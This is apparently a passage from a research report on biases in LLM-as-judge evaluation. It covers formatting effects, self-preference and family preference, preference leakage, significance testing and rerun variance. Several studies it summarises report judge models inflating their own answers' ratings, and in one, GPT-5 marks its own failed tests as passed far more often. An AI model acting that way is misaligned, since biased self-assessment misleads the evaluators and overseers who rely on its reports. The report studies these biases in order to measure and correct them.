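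The effect of a feature is also often nonlinear. Very negative replies beat negative ones 65 percent of the time and neutral ones 54 percent. Arena suggests that these users had asked the chatbot to insult them for fun. The published formula for style features also gives the same value to one heading against none as to twenty against none, although one may help a reader and twenty may be a nuisance. Soumik's results by topic suggest that a judge's coefficient for Markdown should be large for mathematics and close to zero, or negative, for creative writing.

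A harder problem arises when a model always writes in the same style. Suppose that model i has a constant formatting level f_i and that the regression uses simple differences. Then

s_i − s_j + w(f_i − f_j) = (s_i + w·f_i) − (s_j + w·f_j).

If each model formatted all its answers the same way, the verdicts would determine only the sum s_i + w·f_i, where s_i is model i's strength and w·f_i is its formatting bonus. A strong model with a small bonus would fit the verdicts exactly as well as a weaker model with a large one. In practice, formatting varies somewhat from prompt to prompt, so the regression can estimate w, but the estimate relies on answers whose formatting differs from the model's usual style.

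Adjusting for formatting can change a model's lead substantially. Suppose model A always uses headings and lists, model B never does, and A leads by 100 Elo points. If the effect of this formatting, estimated from the other models' results, is 0.2 in log-odds, A's adjusted lead is 65 points. If the estimate is 0.5, the adjusted lead is 13 points.

Correcting for Markdown moved OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth in Scale AI's ranking. The model's API didn't consistently return Markdown, and Scale AI showed users the raw output. Correcting for length instead put o3 tenth, and correcting for loading time put it eleventh. With all three corrections, it was ninth again. Scale AI acknowledges that the formatting problem may still confound the result.

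The coefficients also depend on the judge. Markdown has almost no average effect on GPT-4o's verdicts, but Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always picks the response that uses it, so an evaluator has to refit the regression after changing the judge. Chatbot Arena's coefficients would undercorrect Gemini's verdicts and might overcorrect GPT-4o's.

### When formatting is part of quality

Some of the preference for formatting is surely deserved. Numbered steps make instructions easier to follow, and a reader can compare five database products faster in a table than in a paragraph. A model that uses tables where they help gives better answers, and style control removes part of the credit for that. Soumik's study supports this view, since most of its judges preferred Markdown far more strongly for technical answers, where structure should help readers most, than for stories.

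Length raises the same difficulty. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and better.

Training a judge against style can also overcorrect. After Zhou and colleagues trained it this way, Qwen2.5-7B was right on 72.1 percent of the original pairs but 77.4 percent of the rewritten ones, in which the worse answer had the attractive feature. A judge that had only learned to ignore such features should have been about equally accurate on both. The added features in its training examples consistently favoured the worse answer, so the judge may have learned to treat them as a sign of a bad answer and to penalize correct answers for being well organized.

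An easy first test is to convert both answers to plain text and run the judge again. The change in the win rate shows how much formatting contributed, without any assumption about the shape of its effect, but it doesn't show whether that contribution was deserved. The randomized trials of length and Markdown that LMSYS planned in 2024 wouldn't show this either if they measured only votes, because a vote can reflect both usefulness and visual appeal.

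To tell whether a judge's preference for Markdown reflects quality or bias, researchers need to measure an outcome other than preference. They could prepare each answer in Markdown and in prose, check that the content is identical, and randomly assign readers to use one version for a task, such as repairing a program, finding a planted error or answering questions about the text. If readers work faster or more accurately with Markdown, formatting is part of quality for that kind of prompt. If they do equally well with both versions while the judge still picks Markdown 88 percent of the time, the judge's preference is bias.

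The experiment should test technical and creative prompts separately, because the answer may well differ. It would also need far more readers than Soumik's check, in which two annotators made 60 choices. Measuring people's own preference to within 3 percentage points takes about 1,070 independent choices for each kind of prompt.

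## Do judges favour their own answers and those of related models?

Many judges favour their own answers and those of related models, but raw votes greatly exaggerate the effect. A judge that prefers its own answers may be right, because a strong model often writes better answers than its opponents. Self-preference is the extent to which a judge favours its own answers more than their quality justifies. Family preference is the same bias towards other models from the judge's family or developer. To measure either, researchers have to estimate what an impartial judge would have decided.

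### Gold judgments

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the open model Qwen2.5-72B's answers to AlpacaEval instructions with those of Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen's win rate was 52.3 percent when Qwen was the judge, 50.0 percent when Llama was, and 54.5 percent when three models from outside both families were. By the outside models' standard, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers and Llama overrated its own, so the gap between Qwen's and Llama's results is not evidence of self-preference by Qwen.

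Chen and colleagues call the majority verdict of the three outside models the gold judgment. Let δ be the quality advantage of the judge's own answer, in log-odds, and b the judge's bias towards itself. The DBG score, the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge, is

DBG = average over prompts of [logistic(δ + b) − logistic(δ)].

A judge's self-preference score is the win rate it gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold judges give them. Qwen's score is −2.2 points and Llama's is +4.5.

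The DBG score also has a ceiling effect. A bias of 0.4 in log-odds adds 9.9 points when the two models are equally good, but only 1.6 points when the judge's answers deserve to win 95 percent of the time. A low DBG score is therefore weak evidence of impartiality when the judge is much stronger than its opponent.

Small judges had some of the highest DBG scores. Against Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B only 2.1. Much of this difference may come from poor judging. If the gold judges give a small model a 5 percent win rate and the model picks winners at random, it will give itself 50 percent and have a DBG score of 45 points without any self-preference.

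The gold judges are also language models and may have biases too. On 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, they agreed with human annotators 74 percent of the time. They gave the larger model a win rate of 66 percent, and the annotators gave it 63 percent. With 26 disagreements, the 3-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so this check can't validate DBG scores of only 2 or 3 points.

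### Votes for other models' wrong answers

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate self-preference from poor judging by using the judge as its own control. They take prompts on which the judge's own answer is wrong, or worse than an opponent's, and record how likely the judge is to vote for it anyway. They then replace it with another model's answer that also loses to the opponent's, and ask the judge again. The difference on prompt x is

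Δ(x) = s(own answer over opponent's) − s(other model's answer over opponent's),

where s is the probability that the judge votes for the first answer named. A judge that is merely confused by a hard question should vote for both bad answers about equally often, so the average of Δ should be near zero. A paired t-test, which divides that average by its standard error, shows whether the excess could be chance. Roytburg and colleagues call this control the evaluator quality baseline.

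They applied it to experiments from four earlier studies, with 37,448 evaluation pairs. The table shows some of the results as average vote probabilities, in percent.

| Judge | Test | Votes for its own bad answer | Votes for another model's bad answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU, multiple choice | 35.5 | 35.2 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval | 37.6 | 32.7 | +4.9 |
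| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0 | 42.7 | +19.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5 | 20.6 | +22.9 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 47.2 | 70.0 | −22.8 |

On average, the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. That average includes relative reductions above 100 percent, which occurred when the judge preferred the other model's bad answer to its own. Capping each reduction at 100 percent would lower the average to about 85 percent.

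The remaining bias is large for some judges. But even Qwen2.5-72B's excess of 19 points would raise a win rate by less than 19 points, because it applies only when Qwen's own answer is worse. If that happens on 30 percent of prompts, the win rate Qwen gives itself would rise by about 6 points. Asking judges to reason step by step before voting did not reliably reduce the bias.

The control has weaknesses. Two answers can both lose to the same opponent and still differ in quality. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers that made the same mistake as the judge's, and got consistent but less precise results. If the other model belongs to the judge's family, the subtraction also removes family preference and may leave too low an estimate of self-preference. The method also leaves out prompts where the judge's answer is actually better. On open-ended tasks, it relies on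 other language models to decide which answer is better.

### Four families judging each other

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied family preference with a crossed design, in which every judge evaluates every pair of candidates. The models came from four open families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5), which form six pairs. Four judges compared each pair on 194 prompts in both answer orders, giving 9,312 judgments. No judge evaluated its own answers.

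Awuni and colleagues estimate Qwen's bias by comparing the support Qwen's answers get from the Qwen judge with the support they get from the other three judges. In a table with a row for each judge and a column for each candidate family, this comparison stays within Qwen's column. An obvious alternative is to stay within Qwen's row and compare the support the Qwen judge gives Qwen with the support it gives the other families.

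| Family | Support from its own judge | Own judge's average support for other families | Row-wise estimate | Other judges' average support for this family | Column-wise estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | +16.0 | 54.4% | +7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 48.6% | +5.6 | 50.9% | +3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 48.6% | +5.7 | 45.9% | +8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | −0.4 | 42.1% | +7.6 |

When the comparison holds the answers fixed, the Qwen and Yi judges favour their own families' answers equally. The row-wise estimates make Qwen look very biased and Yi almost perfectly fair because the whole panel rated Qwen's answers strongest and Yi's weakest. Judges from other families gave Qwen 54.4 percent of their support, so some of the Qwen judge's support reflects quality. Yi's judge gave Yi slightly less than half of its support, but that was much more than the other judges gave it.

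The algebra shows the same thing. Write the support that judge j gives family c as

P(j, c) = 0.5 + q_c + g_jc,

where q_c is the family's general strength and g_jc is the extra support from this particular judge. For four families, the row-wise estimate for family f equals (4/3)(q_f + g_ff), while the column-wise estimate equals (4/3)g_ff. The row-wise estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' Bradley–Terry strengths. For the column-wise estimates, the correlation was −0.24.

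The average column-wise lift was 6.7 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). This slightly overstates the gain over a neutral judge, because the other three judges favour their own families, which lowers the win rates of other models. If all the judges were neutral, the average in the table's first column of figures would be 50 percent. It is about 55, so the gain over a neutral judge is about 5 points.

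The family effect held up in several checks. In a regression on 248 comparisons with agreed human labels, controlling for those labels didn't reduce it. But its size ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points across 72 ways of running the analysis, and removing Qwen from the judges cut the main estimate to 3.7 points.

Position bias probably hid some of the family preference. Swapping the order of the answers reversed 55.4 percent of verdicts overall and 78.8 percent of Gemma's. Each reversed pair counted as a tie, so any family preference on that pair was lost. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the lift was 21.1 points. This figure isn't an estimate corrected for position bias, because the consistent pairs were not a random sample and came disproportionately from some judges.

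Awuni and colleagues compared the 6.7-point lift with the gaps in length-controlled win rate between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, retrieved in May 2026. The lift was larger than 8 of the 9 gaps, and the median gap was 1.09 points. Even the 5-point gain over a neutral judge is more than four times that median.

This is only a comparison of scale, since the lift comes from other models and mostly other prompts. Family preference also affects the gap between two closely ranked models only if the judge favours one more than the other, so it would not reorder two models from families unrelated to the judge's. But when only one of the two comes from the judge's family, a lead of 1 or 2 points for that model is poor evidence that it is better.

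### Familiar wording as a possible cause

Judges may favour text to which they assign high probability. Awuni and colleagues measured the probability each judge assigned to the start of each answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for other answers, so a typical token was about twice as probable in answers from the judge's own family.

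They then added this difference in likelihood to a regression that already controlled for quality, style and length. The coefficient for belonging to the judge's family fell 61 percent, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant.

This supports familiarity as a mechanism but doesn't prove that it causes 61 percent of the bias. Adding a variable to this kind of regression can change the coefficients even if the variable isn't on the causal path. The same training could also make a model family's answers both more predictable to its judge and better by that judge's standards. A direct test would change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

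Chen and colleagues came closer to such a test by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style. When that style was "attractive", the DBG score of base Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Wording and layout therefore seem to matter, though part of the score remained after the rewriting.

### Medical answers and story ideas

Two studies of newer models appear to reach opposite conclusions. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with their sources hidden. The main measure is the average rank an answer gets from the seven outside judges minus the rank it gets from its own model. Like the column-wise estimate, it holds the answer fixed and changes the judge.

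All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 positions. The table shows five of the judges, with two other measures from the same study.

| Judge | Positions gained from own judge | Extra points from own judge, on a 0–5 scale | Win rate the judge gives itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
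| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The outside judges also ranked Claude Opus 5's answers first overall, so the win rate alone doesn't show that it is the most biased judge. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than other judges did, yet ranked them more than two places higher. This can happen if a judge marks everyone strictly, so raw scores are a poor measure of self-preference.

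Each answer is ranked against seven others, so moving up one position means beating one more of them. The average gain of 1.22 positions is therefore equivalent to about 17 points of win rate. The eight judges gave their own answers an average win rate of 65 percent, where neutral judges would average 50. By this measure, self-preference adds about 15 points, or three times the family preference that Awuni and colleagues found, although the models and tasks differ.

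Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no such preference when they removed the models' own wording. Ten models each chose 20 story ideas from a fixed list of 200, and repeated the task 30 times. Each model had recognizable tastes, but all the selections used the list's wording. The models then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made each one.

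Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average ratings. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. After a regression adjusted for each judge's severity and each model's skill at choosing, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. Excluding two judges that gave almost every selection similar ratings reduced it to 0.003. Keeping all ten judges and letting the effect vary between them also gave no significant self-preference.

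When Chae and colleagues described a selection as the judge's own, its average rating was 0.43 points higher than when they attributed it to another language model. The effect was about the same whether or not the label was true. By contrast, when Ansari and colleagues revealed the models' real names, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. Judges may connect a product name with themselves less readily than the words "your own selection". Neutral labels such as "Assistant A" avoid the bias caused by attribution but don't remove the preferences that judges show in blind comparisons.

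### Why the findings differ

The comparison a study makes determines what it counts as self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues keep the judge fixed and change the answer, which removes the effect of the judge's general tendency to vote for bad answers. Ansari and colleagues keep the answer fixed and change the judge, so they count any disagreement that favours the model that wrote the answer. This can include disagreement that comes from the model's standards rather than from special treatment of its own work. For example, a model that treats citations as a sign of a good medical answer will cite sources when it writes and reward them when it judges. Physicians could say whether that standard is right, but Ansari and colleagues have not yet completed their physician review.

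Noise can also distort the results for a single judge. If a weak model ranks answers partly at random, its own answers move up towards the middle of the ranking, which looks like self-preference. This could explain the small effect for Qwen 3.8 27B, whose answers ranked last. It can't explain the effect for Claude Opus 5, because noise would pull its top-ranked answers down. The problem doesn't affect the average over all eight judges either, since pure noise would give an average win rate of 50 percent.

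*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found much more self-preference when judges compared two answers directly than when they checked the same answers against a list of yes-or-no criteria. Some self-preference remained with the checklists, even when a program could verify every criterion. On programming problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was its own as when the code came from unrelated models. Such errors were uncommon, since 97 percent of GPT-5's verdicts were correct overall. They may occur because a judge that misread a problem when solving it misreads it again when marking the solution.

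A bias in a judge's scores does not necessarily change its ranking. *GAUGE* (2026) compares two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on AI agents that handle simulated customers. Claude scored the agents built on Claude higher than GPT-5.5 did. On a seven-point scale, Claude's scores relative to GPT-5.5's were 0.75 points higher for these agents than for the others. The two judges' rankings still had a correlation of 0.92.

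The bias varies enough between judges and tasks that no single correction would suit them all. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 overlooked its own failures 1.54 times as often as unrelated models' failures, while Llama 4 Maverick's ratio was 0.71. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a column-wise comparison and found family preferences of +3.8 points for Gemma, +2.6 for Llama and −2.8 for Qwen. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges with human raters as well as with each other, and found no family effect larger than 0.035 standard deviations in any of three families.

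The studies are therefore compatible. Judges often favour answers written in a style like their own, but the size of the effect varies greatly, and some judges show none. There is weaker evidence that judges favour an answer because they recognize it as their own.

### When the judge is also the reference

The direction of the bias in a win rate depends on which of the two answers the judge favours. The measured log-odds of a win are roughly

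δ + b_candidate − b_reference,

where δ is the candidate's real advantage and each b is the judge's extra support for that model. Only the difference between the two b terms matters.

| Judge's relation to the two models | Effect on the candidate's win rate |
|---|---|
| Judge is the reference model, candidate is unrelated | Lower |
| Judge is the reference model, candidate is from its family | Probably lower, but by less |
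| Judge is from the candidate's family, reference is unrelated | Higher |
| Judge is from the same family as both | The two effects partly cancel |
| Judge is unrelated to both | No family effect expected |

AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and reference, so self-preference should lower the scores of unrelated challengers. If the bias adds 0.2 in log-odds in favour of the reference, a candidate that would otherwise win 50 percent of comparisons wins 45 percent, and one that would win 90 percent wins 88. The reference model's score stays at 50 percent, so its entry doesn't show the bias. A challenger that is slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo can therefore rank below it.

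If the bias against every unrelated challenger is the same, their order doesn't change. But the bias may lower other OpenAI models' scores less than Anthropic's or Google's, which improves their relative position. Arena-Hard 2.0's official setup uses Gemini 2.5 as the judge and OpenAI's o3-mini as the reference for hard prompts, so any family preference would instead favour Google's candidates. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, it would favour the reference over candidates from other developers.

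Dubois and colleagues tested AlpacaEval with three judges. Each row of the table gives one judge's length-controlled win rates for five candidates, always with GPT-4 Turbo as the reference.

| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0 | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50.0 | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
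| Mistral Large | 50.0 | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

All three judges produced the same ranking, and both Claude and Mistral preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers to their own. The scores still show signs of self-preference. Compared with GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts, Claude's raised its own score by 2.9 points and lowered those of the other three challengers by 2.6 to 9.7 points. Mistral's raised its own score by 12.8 points and those of the other three by 4.1 to 9.6 points.

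The table doesn't clearly show that GPT-4 Turbo favours its own answers over the challengers'. If it did so more than other judges, all four challengers should score higher when another model judges. They do with Mistral, but three of the four score lower with Claude. Judges also rate GPT-4 Turbo's answers differently for other reasons, and five models are too few to separate these effects. Dubois and colleagues conclude that self-preference exists but is often smaller than the differences between models. That was a reasonable reading of these widely spaced scores, but self-preference could still matter when models are 1 point apart.

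### Training on the judge's answers

A judge can also favour a candidate from outside its own model family. Developers often train new models on answers written by stronger ones. If the stronger model later acts as the judge, it may favour its own style in the new model's answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 in *Preference Leakage*.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. They then compared these student models with each other, using the three teachers as judges. Their preference leakage score is roughly

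(win rate from own teacher − win rate from other teacher) / (sum of the two win rates),

averaged over the two students in a pair. For Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 28.7 percent on Arena-Hard and 18.4 percent on AlpacaEval. If the effect is symmetrical, 18.4 percent means that each student wins about 59 percent of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 41 percent when the other does.

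The effect wasn't universal, as scores for students of GPT-4o and Llama were between −1.5 and 2.3 percent. It was also weaker when the judge was less closely related to the teacher. For the GPT-4o and Gemini students, the average score across both benchmarks was 23.6 percent when the teacher was the judge, 8.9 percent for a judge from the same series and 2.8 percent for one from a different series of the same family.

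The training method also mattered. Direct preference optimization, in which the teacher only chose between pairs of answers, gave an average of 5.2 percent. Showing the model a few of the teacher's answers in the prompt, without training, gave −2.7 percent.

The judges could not reliably recognize their students' answers, but a small text classifier identified the right teacher 82.4 percent of the time. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. These results suggest that the judges respond to writing habits the students inherited from their teachers, and can do so without identifying the author.

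On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo is both judge and reference, a candidate trained on GPT-4 Turbo's answers would lose some comparisons because the judge prefers the reference, but win others because it resembles the judge. Suppose two candidates, only one of them trained on those answers, would each win 40 percent of comparisons under an unbiased judge. If the judge's preference for the reference lowers both candidates' log-odds of winning by 0.2, the unrelated candidate scores 35 percent. If resemblance to the judge then raises the other's log-odds by 0.3, it scores 42 percent, 7 points higher despite equal quality.

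The simplest precaution is to choose a judge unrelated to both the reference and the candidates. If the candidates come from many developers, evaluators can use judges from several families and report each judge's results separately. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Models can also be related because one was trained on another's output, which is harder to check because developers rarely disclose which models generated their training data.

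## How large must a gap between two models be to count?

On 500 prompts, a gap between two models must be at least about 2 percentage points near the ceiling, or 4 to 6 points in the middle of the scale, before chance in the selection of prompts becomes an unlikely explanation. These thresholds apply to a single planned comparison with one judge. A gap can also appear because the judge's verdicts vary between runs, because its instructions favor one model, or because it errs consistently in one direction.

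| Source of uncertainty | How to measure it | Do more prompts reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of prompts | Paired test on the verdicts for each prompt | Yes |
| Repeated judge runs | Run the same setup again | Yes, because the changes partly cancel |
| Judge setup | Change the instructions or the judge model | No |
| Systematic judge error | Compare verdicts with human labels | No |

### The paired test

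Suppose candidate A beats the reference model on 475 of 500 prompts and candidate B beats it on 485, for win rates of 95 and 97 percent. Both answered the same prompts, so an evaluator can compare their results prompt by prompt.

| | B wins | B loses |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 465 | 10 |
| A loses | 20 | 5 |

Only 30 prompts are informative, and B did better on 20 of them. If the candidates were equally good, each of those prompts would be like a coin toss, and one candidate or the other would win 20 or more about 10 percent of the time. The two-sided p-value is therefore about 0.10, above the usual limit of 0.05, so the 2-point gap could easily be chance.

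This is the sign test from Don-Yehiya and colleagues' sample-size calculation. For plain wins and losses, it is the same as McNemar's exact test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B word by word. Matching outcomes makes the test more powerful by removing differences in difficulty between items.

The two win rates alone don't determine the result. In every row of the next table, A scores 95 percent and B scores 97.

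| Prompts only B wins | Prompts only A wins | Prompts both lose | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 13 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 10 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 15 | 0 | 0.15 |

A 2-point gap is good evidence that one model is better if the two models mostly fail on the same prompts, but not if they fail on different ones. Readers who have only the leaderboard can't check this, which is a good reason to publish the verdict on every prompt.

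The smallest gap that reaches significance on 500 prompts depends on how often the two outcomes differ.

| Prompts with different outcomes | Smallest significant split | Gap in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 12–2 | 2.0 points |
| 30 | 21–9 | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 61–39 | 4.4 points |
| 200 | 115–85 | 6.0 points |

Near the ceiling few outcomes can differ, so the required gap is smaller, but the percentage scale also compresses real improvements there.

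For graded verdicts, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, offers a permutation test. The test repeatedly flips the signs of the per-prompt differences at random and counts how often the average is at least as large as the observed one. The library also gives a confidence interval for the average difference, which is more useful than a p-value alone. In the 20–10 example, the interval for B's lead runs from about −0.1 to 4.1 points, so the data fit anything from no lead to a substantial one.

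### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

Readers often check whether two models' error bars overlap. In the example, A's 95 percent interval runs from 93.1 to 96.9 and B's from 95.5 to 98.5. These intervals overlap whether the p-value is 0.15 or 0.01.

The check is too strict even for independent samples. If each score has a standard error of s, the intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 2 × 1.96s = 3.92s. But the standard error of the difference is √2 × s, so a gap of 2.77s is already significant. Scores on the same prompts are usually correlated as well, because a prompt that is hard for one candidate tends to be hard for the other. With a correlation of r, the required gap is

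1.96 × s × √(2(1 − r)).

At r = 0.5 this is 1.96s, half the gap that the overlap check requires. Intervals that don't overlap are good evidence of a difference, but an overlap is weak evidence either way.

Ayyagari avoided this mistake when testing how well leaderboards separate neighbouring models. Each of 20,000 simulated leaderboards used the same random sample of the benchmark's prompts for both models, with one judge run per prompt. A pair counted as separated if the higher-ranked model stayed ahead in at least 95 percent of the simulations. With ten candidates and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, 6 of the 9 neighbouring pairs on Arena-Hard failed this test, as did 4 of 9 on AlpacaEval. Fewer pairs would fail if the models were further apart in strength, but people pay attention to leaderboards where models are close.

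### Ranks among many models

Ranking 28 models on a leaderboard means comparing 378 pairs. If all the models were equally good and an analyst tested each pair at the 5 percent level, about 19 pairs would look significantly different by chance. A reader who picks out the most striking gap after seeing the table also risks mistaking chance for a real difference, even without running any tests.

*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of interval for a model's rank. A marginal interval has a 95 percent chance of containing one model's true rank. Simultaneous intervals have a 95 percent chance of all containing their models' true ranks. They are usually wider, but they stay valid even when a reader chooses which models to look at after seeing the results.

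The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to widen them, divides the 5 percent error rate by the number of comparisons. The last column shows the effect when the standard error of a paired difference is 1.1 points, as in the 20–10 example.

| Question | Comparisons | Standard errors needed | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is B better than A, a pair chosen in advance? | 1 | 1.96 | 2.2 points |
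| Where does B rank among 28 models? | 27 | 3.11 | 3.4 points |
| Where does every model rank? | 378 | 3.82 | 4.2 points |

*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty* uses Holm's procedure, which is slightly less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It compares the smallest p-value with the Bonferroni limit, the second smallest with 5 percent divided by one less than the number of comparisons, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit.

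The pairwise results then give a range for each model's rank. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), two models' order is resolved if the interval for their difference excludes zero. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* counts the resolved pairs. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models shown to be better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number shown to be worse. If 5 of a model's 27 rivals are shown to be better and 14 are shown to be worse, it ranks somewhere from 6th to 14th, so an evaluator could not say that it belongs in the top ten.

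### Running the same judge again

In October 2026, Yorke measured run-to-run variation with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Yorke used the same answers from the candidate, GPT-4.1 mini, and the reference, o3-mini, to Arena-Hard 2.0's 500 hard prompts in every run. The judge was a single dated version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, which should make a model always choose its most probable next word. Even at this setting, services that run models for many users at once don't always return identical text.

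Three runs with Arena-Hard's standard instructions gave scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. On average, 21.2 percent of prompts changed outcome (win, tie or loss) between two runs, a share called the test–retest disagreement. The score changed little because these shifts largely cancelled out. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards the candidate and 49 towards the reference.

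Most of these changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0 percent of prompts switched from one winner to the other. The closest comparisons changed most often. Of the prompts that a separate run had scored as exact ties, 43.4 percent changed outcome, compared with about 5 percent of those with the clearest winners.

Even the small movement in the score changed the candidate's rank. GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 in the three runs when scored with Arena-Hard's own method against published verdicts on 27 other models. Several models ranked near it were within about 2 points.

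Yorke chose a pair of models with a win rate near 50 percent, where close comparisons are common, so 21.2 percent is probably high for an ordinary pair. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times at temperature zero and found that far fewer verdicts changed, from 0.13 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard to 9.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval. Those judges made one call per comparison, while each of Yorke's outcomes combines two calls, so a change in either call can alter the outcome.

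In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran two small OpenAI judges 50 times on each of 29 pairs of answers. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. This measure differs from Yorke's. If there are only two possible verdicts and a judge gives the minority one with probability m, two runs disagree with probability 2m(1 − m). An average m of 13.6 percent therefore implies that two runs disagree 14 to 23 percent of the time.

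The rates differed sharply between questions. The median was only 4 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 6 percent for GPT-4.1-mini, but more than a quarter of the questions had rates above 20 percent. These runs used a temperature of 1, and at temperature 0 the averages fell to 2.8 and 7.9 percent. Yagubyan also randomized the order of the answers, so some of the variation may come from position bias.

A majority vote of 11 runs matched the 50-run verdict 95 percent of the time, while a single run matched it 86.6 percent of the time. For the less stable half of the questions, a majority vote of 15 runs matched it only 90 percent of the time. The study covers few questions, all with two good answers, and both judges come from one company.

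Yagubyan warns that 13.6 wrong outcomes per 100 questions could reverse the order of models up to 10 points apart. Rerun noise alone would rarely reverse a 10-point gap, because the errors don't all favour the same model. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation they cause in a model's score is at most 3.4 points on 100 questions and 1.5 points on 500.

For a win rate, new prompts are a better use of judge calls than reruns. Suppose that a candidate wins half the time and that two runs disagree on a share f of prompts. With N prompts, R runs of each and no ties, the standard error in percentage points is

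100 × √((0.25 − f/2 + f/(2R)) / N).

With 500 prompts and f = 5 percent, the error is 2.24 points for one run and 2.18 for two. Using the same number of calls as those two runs to judge 1,000 prompts once each lowers it to 1.58. Even at f = 20 percent, two runs on 500 prompts only lower the error to 2.00.

Ayyagari's simulations support this. With Gemini as the judge on Arena-Hard, 6 of 9 neighbouring pairs remained unresolved even after all rerun noise was removed and only the sample of prompts varied. Across seven combinations of judge and benchmark, rerun noise added at most one unresolved pair. Repeated runs are worth doing mainly when someone will use the individual verdicts, for example as training data or to find the prompts on which a new model got worse.

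### Changing the judge setup

Yorke also tested seven other sets of instructions, combining three changes: making accuracy the main criterion, asking for a verdict label without reasoning, and telling the judge that the prompts came from a coding-assistance task. Yorke subtracted the two setups' average test–retest disagreement from the share of changed outcomes to show how much disagreement the new instructions added.

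| Change to the standard instructions | Change in score | Outcomes changed | Excess over reruns, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 1 point | 21.2% | – |
| Coding description | +0.47 | 23.3% | 3.8 |
| Accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 6.7 |
| Accuracy first, coding description | −0.35 | 28.2% | 7.9 |
| Label only | −4.09 | 41.6% | 28.2 |
| Label only, coding description | −3.52 | 37.7% | 23.6 |
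| Accuracy first, label only | −3.96 | 46.6% | 35.0 |
| All three | −3.71 | 44.3% | 32.0 |

Asking for accuracy first barely moved the score but changed more than a quarter of the outcomes. Asking for only a label lowered the score by about 4 points, mostly because the share of ties rose from 18.5 to 43.5 percent. The label-only setup also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors, so removing the explanation may not have caused the drop. Its verdicts were much more repeatable, with a test–retest disagreement of 5.6 percent, but that doesn't make them more accurate, because a judge that defaults to a tie in unclear cases will also be consistent.

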